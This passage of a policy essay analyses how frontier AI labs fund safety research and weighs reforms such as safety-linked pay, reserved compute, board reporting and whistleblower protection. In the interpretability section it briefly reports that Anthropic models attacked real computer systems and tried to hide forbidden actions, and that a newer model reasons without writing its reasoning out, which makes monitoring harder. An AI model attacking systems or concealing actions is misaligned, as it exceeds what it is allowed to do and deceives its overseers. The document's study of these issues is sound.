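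None of these accounts gives safety research's share of compute before or after the cuts. Researchers who did not work on language models were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. Most safety research at OpenAI is about language models, so it may have suffered less than video or robotics. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres. This does not show what happened to the teams' budgets.

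### Open research at Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta started moving towards product-focused models before it replaced its research leaders. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, set up Meta's research group FAIR in 2013 to do long-term work and publish it openly. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Mark Zuckerberg created a separate product group for generative AI, which took over developing the Llama models from FAIR. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

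Meta made a bigger change in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April, and that summer Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. LeCun left to start a company.

The market explains this case better than the research leader's background does. The first shift went against the views of Meta's best-known scientist and came two years before Wang arrived, at the point when competitive pressure would be expected to cause it. Wang may have made the second shift faster or harsher, but Zuckerberg picked him after Llama 4 had disappointed, so the decision to change course probably came before his appointment.

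Google DeepMind provides a simpler test because Demis Hassabis led it before and after its publication rules changed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for researchers to publish by adding internal reviews and holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. These restrictions are what competition would predict, especially since ChatGPT is based on the transformer, a design Google researchers had published in 2017. Hassabis's background would predict more openness, because he had built DeepMind's reputation on published science.

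The market explanation fits better, though Hassabis's job had changed. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and he became responsible for Gemini, Google's flagship model. He may have had the same views as before but more to lose from helping competitors.

In Gan's model of the race, secrecy helps keep labs racing. If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, publication would have a weaker effect because it is delayed and incomplete. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a lab's research. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities increasingly struggle to reproduce or challenge work on proprietary models.

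The new rules restricted what DeepMind published, but the report doesn't show that the company moved staff or compute. A team could have published half as many papers on the same budget.

### Anthropic's interpretability programme

Anthropic's early support for interpretability is the strongest case for the leader explanation, and it benefited safety research. Chris Olah had studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. His team spent years trying to break models into parts people could understand and to work out how those parts produce a model's behaviour. The work was unlikely to earn money soon, and a young company short of compute could easily have put it off.

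Olah's colleagues probably had their own reasons to support him, since the founders shared a concern about safety. The programme may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers and distinguish itself from OpenAI. Still, it's hard to see why the market alone would have favoured it so early.

In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from trying to explain models fully over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

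The change came in the year Anthropic prepared to go public, so commercial pressure could have played a part. Lindsey gives safety reasons instead. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what it writes may miss signs of trouble. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. These reasons are plausible, but a team trying to protect its budget would probably give them too.

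A similar change at Google DeepMind helps separate the explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems it can help solve directly and checks its progress with experiments. It had earlier published disappointing results for a popular method of breaking models into understandable parts.

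Two teams with different leaders and owners therefore reached much the same conclusion within about a year, so one leader's background is an unlikely cause. Competition could have affected both companies, but the teams had also run into similar scientific problems while the dangers they studied were becoming more urgent. I think the research results best explain the change, though we can't check that without knowing what each company told its team about funding.

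The new approach should also make safety researchers easier to reward, because a manager can see within 18 months whether a monitor catches bad behaviour.

### How much of a lab's work is safety research?

No frontier lab publishes the share of its staff or compute that goes to safety research, so outsiders have to estimate it from partial information. A very rough estimate for OpenAI is 3% to 6% of staff, based on the number of long-term safety staff that Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. The superalignment team had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it. These figures leave out most of the people who work on everyday product safety.

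There is even less evidence on compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. The accounts don't separate capabilities research, safety research and any other internal uses within that share.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on technical safety published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches, the largest of which were improving human feedback and understanding models' internal mechanisms. They found few or no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting, designing models to be safe from the start, or deliberately creating misaligned models to study.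 They expected companies to have little incentive to do more work in these three areas.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) used a much wider definition. It classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, about 12%, as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies and six American universities, so this is not the companies' own share. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and model testing, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined.

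Both counts suggest that companies prefer safety research that helps them prepare a model for release. The market could explain this preference, but so could leaders' tendency to value what they know from building models.

Paper counts are a poor guide to resources, because labs may publish safety findings more freely than capabilities findings. Suppose a lab produces 100 capabilities results and 10 safety results, and publishes 10 of the capabilities results and 8 of the safety results. Safety would make up 44% of its papers but only 9% of its results. At a lab that keeps most of its safety work internal, as Calvin French-Owen said OpenAI did, paper counts could instead understate safety's share.

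### What a larger share would cost

Gan's model of compute allocation assumes that a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the companion paper on the race, Gan labels the 50% as "imposed" and the 5% as "assumed".

More compute for safety has to come from capabilities research or from customers. Capabilities advance at the rate

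pace = *φ* × √(*x* × *K*)

where *K* is the lab's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capabilities research, and *φ* is how much the current model helps with that research. Because of the square root, a cut in *x* slows progress by a smaller proportion.

The table shows what happens if a lab doubles safety's share to 10%. The arrival times come from Gan's formula and assume that total compute doubles every six months.

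| | Starting split | Customers give up compute | Capabilities research gives up compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Safety research | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Customers | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Time to AI that surpasses human scientists | 18 months | 18 months | About 18.6 months |

The companion paper assumes that half of a lab's learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling that share would speed up learning by only about 21%.

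To compare the two sources of compute, Gan imagines a regulator who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting delays and lost services for customers. If customers can use most of the compute that becomes free once capabilities research is finished, delaying that research would hurt them a lot, so taking the extra safety compute from customers does less harm. Otherwise, taking it from capabilities research does less harm.

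The answer also depends on the starting split. Once capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan treats the 73% in the lab's accounts as above this threshold. But that figure includes safety research and other internal uses. If those took more than about 9 percentage points, capabilities research would fall below the threshold.

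In Gan's main example, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The extra safety compute, most of it used early, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures aren't estimates of the real risk. They also depend heavily on how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

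The model describes what a regulator should choose, not how labs decide, but it gives a rough idea of how much freedom competition leaves a research leader. Moving 5% of a lab's compute from capabilities to safety would delay a year and a half of work by about two and a half weeks. In a very close race, the lab could lose its lead as a result. If it were a few months ahead, it could accept the delay, and the research leader's own view of safety research would matter more.

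## Which changes to promotion and pay could strengthen safety research?

Reserving compute for safety research would be the most direct change a lab could make, because it would work whoever became research leader. New promotion criteria or pay rules would act more slowly and would depend on managers recognising good safety work. They could also encourage people to hide problems, as people in other industries have hidden accidents when their employers rewarded low accident numbers.

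| Proposal | What it would change | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count safety work in every promotion | Who becomes a research leader | Microsoft does this for security |
| Create senior technical posts for safety researchers | Who stays and gains influence | Unclear, because labs don't publish their levels |
| Tie executives' pay to safety | What leaders choose to fund | Microsoft does this for security |
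| Reserve compute for safety research | How much it gets, whoever leads | OpenAI promised this in 2023 but supplied far less |
| Have the safety leader report to the board | Who settles disputes and judges the safety leader | An EU code asks for something similar |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | What objecting costs them | Law in California and the EU |
| Embed outside evaluators | Who can check a lab's claims | OpenAI started in November 2026 |
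| Publish safety staffing and compute | What outsiders can compare | Neither California nor the EU requires it |

### Microsoft's security reforms

The closest precedent is Microsoft's 2024 decision to include security in staff reviews and executive pay. Security has some of the same problems as safety research, since good work often has no visible result. In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email through Microsoft's Exchange service. The Russian group Midnight Blizzard then got into Microsoft executives' email. A US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate.

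Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of executives' bonuses would depend on a security review by the board's compensation committee. The committee would also hear from an independent third party.

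Microsoft gave every employee a "Security Core Priority" that counted directly in their performance review (Computer Weekly, *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*). Staff had to describe what their security work had achieved. For engineers, the priority meant considering security from the start of a design and making products secure by default (The Verge Today, *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*). Senior leaders checked progress every two weeks and the board every quarter (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements*, 2025).

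Security determined little of the chief executive's pay. Fintool's *Satya Nadella* gives a target cash bonus of $7.5 million for the year to June 2025. Financial results determined 70% of the bonus, and security was one of three operational goals that shared the other 30%. If the three counted equally, security was worth $750,000, less than 1% of Nadella's total pay of about $96.5 million. Security mattered more for Judson Althoff, who ran sales. Fintool's *Judson Althoff* puts the operational share of Althoff's bonus at 50%.

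The year before, the board had used its discretion to cut Nadella's pay by much more than the formula could. He had asked for a smaller bonus because of the security failures, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million.

Microsoft reports a lot of progress since then. By July 2026, 99.97% of its user and device combinations had phishing-resistant logins, and it had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress.

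These are the company's own figures, and they mostly count completed tasks rather than prevented break-ins. Serious failures also continued. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. Microsoft also trained staff, appointed deputy security chiefs and changed its engineering defaults during the same period, so nobody can say how much the pay and reviews contributed.

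A lab would find it harder to copy this for alignment than for security. Microsoft can count the accounts that still have weak logins, but nobody has a list of the ways a future model might deceive its developers.

### Safety work in promotions

If a lab asked for evidence of safety work in every promotion case, the effect would depend on how it used that evidence. Suppose one candidate scores 9 for shipping and 3 for safety, while another scores 6 and 8. A lab that requires at least 3 for safety and then picks the better shipper will choose the first candidate, as it would have before. A lab that adds the scores will choose the second, by 14 to 12. Under a minimum requirement, people who ship models might learn something about safety, but not many more safety researchers would end up in charge.

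A promotion rule that applies to everyone can also become a formality. Researchers could sit in on a few safety reviews before applying for promotion, or describe an ordinary improvement to a model as alignment work. Only someone who knows the field would reliably notice this, so a lab should put an experienced safety researcher on every panel that chooses a research leader. The panel would also need people from other fields, because experts can favour work close to their own, as the grant reviewers in Danielle Li's study did.

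Senior technical posts would help safety researchers who don't want to manage, but only if they come with influence as well as a title and a raise. A lab could attach a compute budget to each post and include the holders when leaders choose experiments for a big training run.

A separate promotion ladder for safety researchers could isolate them. Colleagues may not respect a rank that only other safety researchers award, and someone who has spent ten years on that ladder may lack the experience of large training runs that a chief research officer needs. It would probably be better to use the same levels for safety and capabilities researchers, have specialists judge the work, and let people move between the two kinds of team without losing rank.

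### When pay depends on accidents

Companies in hazardous industries have tied pay to safety for decades, but these schemes can be abused. The Shaw Group, a contractor at three nuclear sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company, collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses for low injury rates. Between 2004 and 2006, its safety manager misrecorded more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013). The manager went to prison for six and a half years, and the company repaid twice the bonuses.

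One prosecuted fraud can't show how common this is, and the research is mixed. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found six studies of safety incentives. Only two tested whether the incentives reduced injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting. Another of the six found fewer injuries where employers rewarded safe behaviour, but no effect where they rewarded low injury rates.

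Punishment may discourage reporting more than rewards do. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters. Where employers disciplined injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with about 48% elsewhere. Reporting was about a quarter more common where employers rewarded individuals or groups for low injury numbers. The survey can't establish cause, because employers that offer rewards may also take safety more seriously in other ways.

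People may also hide accidents when no bonus depends directly on them. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) investigated the company that runs most of Britain's railway tracks. For every major injury, such as a broken bone, the reviewers expected about three less serious injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. By 2009–10, Network Rail was reporting about one. The reviewers estimated that two of its divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 of these less serious injuries over five years, or 37% to 42% of the total.

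The reviewers blamed safety targets, league tables, contract terms and fear. They found only an indirect link between injury figures and bonuses, and did not think this link was a significant cause. A lab could therefore have the same problem even if it paid no safety bonuses, if researchers believed that reporting a flaw would delay a launch and hurt their chances of promotion.

A lab's board could use the same method. If reports of minor problems fell sharply while serious ones continued at the same rate, the board should ask whether staff had stopped reporting.

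### Paying executives for safety

Tying executives' pay to safety would change what they have reason to fund, even if the lab kept promoting the same kind of people. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper, found fewer injuries at companies that tied part of executives' pay to workplace safety. Injuries were more common where bonuses depended more on company performance. These results are encouraging, but some of the difference may come from how companies report injuries.

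Small bonuses may matter because people care about more than the money. In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins used interviews, observation and documents to study managers at 11 oil and gas, petrochemical, pipeline and mining companies. People were uncomfortable with the idea that money might influence safety decisions, but incentives still affected managers' priorities, partly because managers wanted approval and recognition. Maslen and Hopkins concluded that companies that pay for financial results should also pay for preventing major accidents, but they did not measure whether such pay reduced accidents.

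A lab would have to choose its measures carefully, because the rate of small, common failures can be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. BP paid bonuses for low injury rates at its Texas City refinery before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. To address rare disasters, Hopkins and Maslen discuss holding back bonuses for several years and rewarding managers for how well they control the risk. A lab could reward leaders for finding serious flaws before release and fixing them on time. Leaders might still look for flaws that are easy to find, so someone outside the research organisation should help set the goals and judge the results.

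Cash bonuses would matter little to leaders who own a large part of their company, such as Anthropic's founders. They would have more to lose if the company delayed when they could sell some of their shares, and cancelled those shares if they concealed a serious danger. The form of share-based pay also matters. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* found more misconduct at companies whose share-based pay gave chief executives more reason to take risks.

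Financial pressure could still outweigh a safety bonus. Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when American companies were under the most pressure to meet earnings forecasts, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*. Labs that sell shares to the public will also face earnings forecasts.

A safety target can also be mainly for show. *Beyond ESG* (2026) raises the possibility that boards add measures to executive pay to win shareholders' votes. It would be a bad sign if a lab announced a safety bonus and then paid it in full every year, whatever happened.

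### Compute that research leaders can't take back

OpenAI's pledge of compute to its superalignment team was so vague that other leaders could refuse the team's requests. A better rule would reserve a share of the lab's *current* compute for safety research every quarter and allow only the board to reduce that share. In a lab with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, a 5% reserve would equal 50,000 H100s, and it would double if the lab's compute doubled.

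Safety teams won't always have enough experiments ready to use their share. If they needed only 30,000 of those chips one month, leaving the other 20,000 idle would be expensive and make the reserve unpopular. They could lend the spare chips for short jobs, but lending them to a large training run would be risky because the lab would be reluctant to interrupt the run when the safety teams wanted them back.

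Leaders might also treat the reserve as a maximum, refusing any request above 5% because safety already has its share. They could relabel projects, filling much of the reserve with human-feedback training that the lab was going to do for its products anyway. Safety researchers would need to control what counts toward the reserve, and an outsider would need to check their decisions.

No lab is known to have run a reserve like this successfully, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. Its drawbacks could be modest, judging by the short delay in Gan's model.

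### Reporting to the board

A safety leader who reported to the board could ask for a delay without depending on the head of research for promotion. Safety researchers could still work in the teams that train models.

Evidence from banking gives some support for this. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had higher share returns and profitability during the 2007–08 financial crisis. But better-run banks may have been more likely to adopt this structure, and shareholder returns do not measure safety for everyone else.

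A board may also care less about safety than the managers do. The 2022 conference paper on workplace safety found that companies that moved to independent boards after a change in American law had more injuries afterward and became less likely to base executive pay partly on safety. The paper suggests that outside directors may focus on short-term earnings. Anthropic's board may be less prone to this, because trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors.

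At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety, and the company said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. But the head of safety reports to a research executive. Regular private meetings between the head of safety and the committee would help, especially if the company also needed the committee's consent to dismiss the head of safety or cut that person's pay.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies should give risk management enough staff, money and compute, and the executive who monitors the most serious risks should not also run research or product development. It isn't clear who has that role at OpenAI, where Mia Glaese is vice president of both research and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

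### What outsiders can do

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has protected lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act.

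SB 53 doesn't cover a capabilities researcher who notices a danger outside their own job, and it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. It therefore probably would not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. Retaliation is also much harder to prove when a company quietly passes someone over for promotion than when it dismisses them.

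Labs can close some of these gaps themselves. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that employees would know what was allowed. Labs can also use pay to silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

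Embedded evaluators can raise problems without depending on the lab for promotion. Sam Altman publicly committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', according to Korbak and colleagues, and OpenAI began its first embedded assessments two months later. Embedded evaluators could also check whether safety teams receive the compute their lab promised them. However, OpenAI's arrangement is voluntary, and evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to embarrass the company.

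Disclosure would help outsiders see whether any of these reforms had changed how a lab allocates its resources. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code requires labs to publish how many people or how much compute they assign to safety research. A useful rule would have to define safety research and keep the definition fixed. Otherwise, a lab could report more safety staff by reclassifying everyone who trains models to refuse harmful requests as a safety researcher.

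Stock-market rules require Microsoft to explain to shareholders how it pays its top executives, which is why outsiders know its bonus formula. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to do the same, so anyone will be able to see whether its executives' pay depends on safety.

### Offers from rivals

A rival's job offer could outweigh any of these internal reforms. Even if a lab promoted safety researchers fairly, people could still choose capabilities work because a rival offered more for it, as xAI did for model training. Legal requirements have the advantage of applying to competing labs at the same time.

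Labs also compete for safety researchers, and they can compete on more than salary. If these researchers value scientific freedom as the biologists in Scott Stern's study seemed to, guaranteed compute and the right to choose their own projects might keep some of them at a lab that can't match the highest offer.
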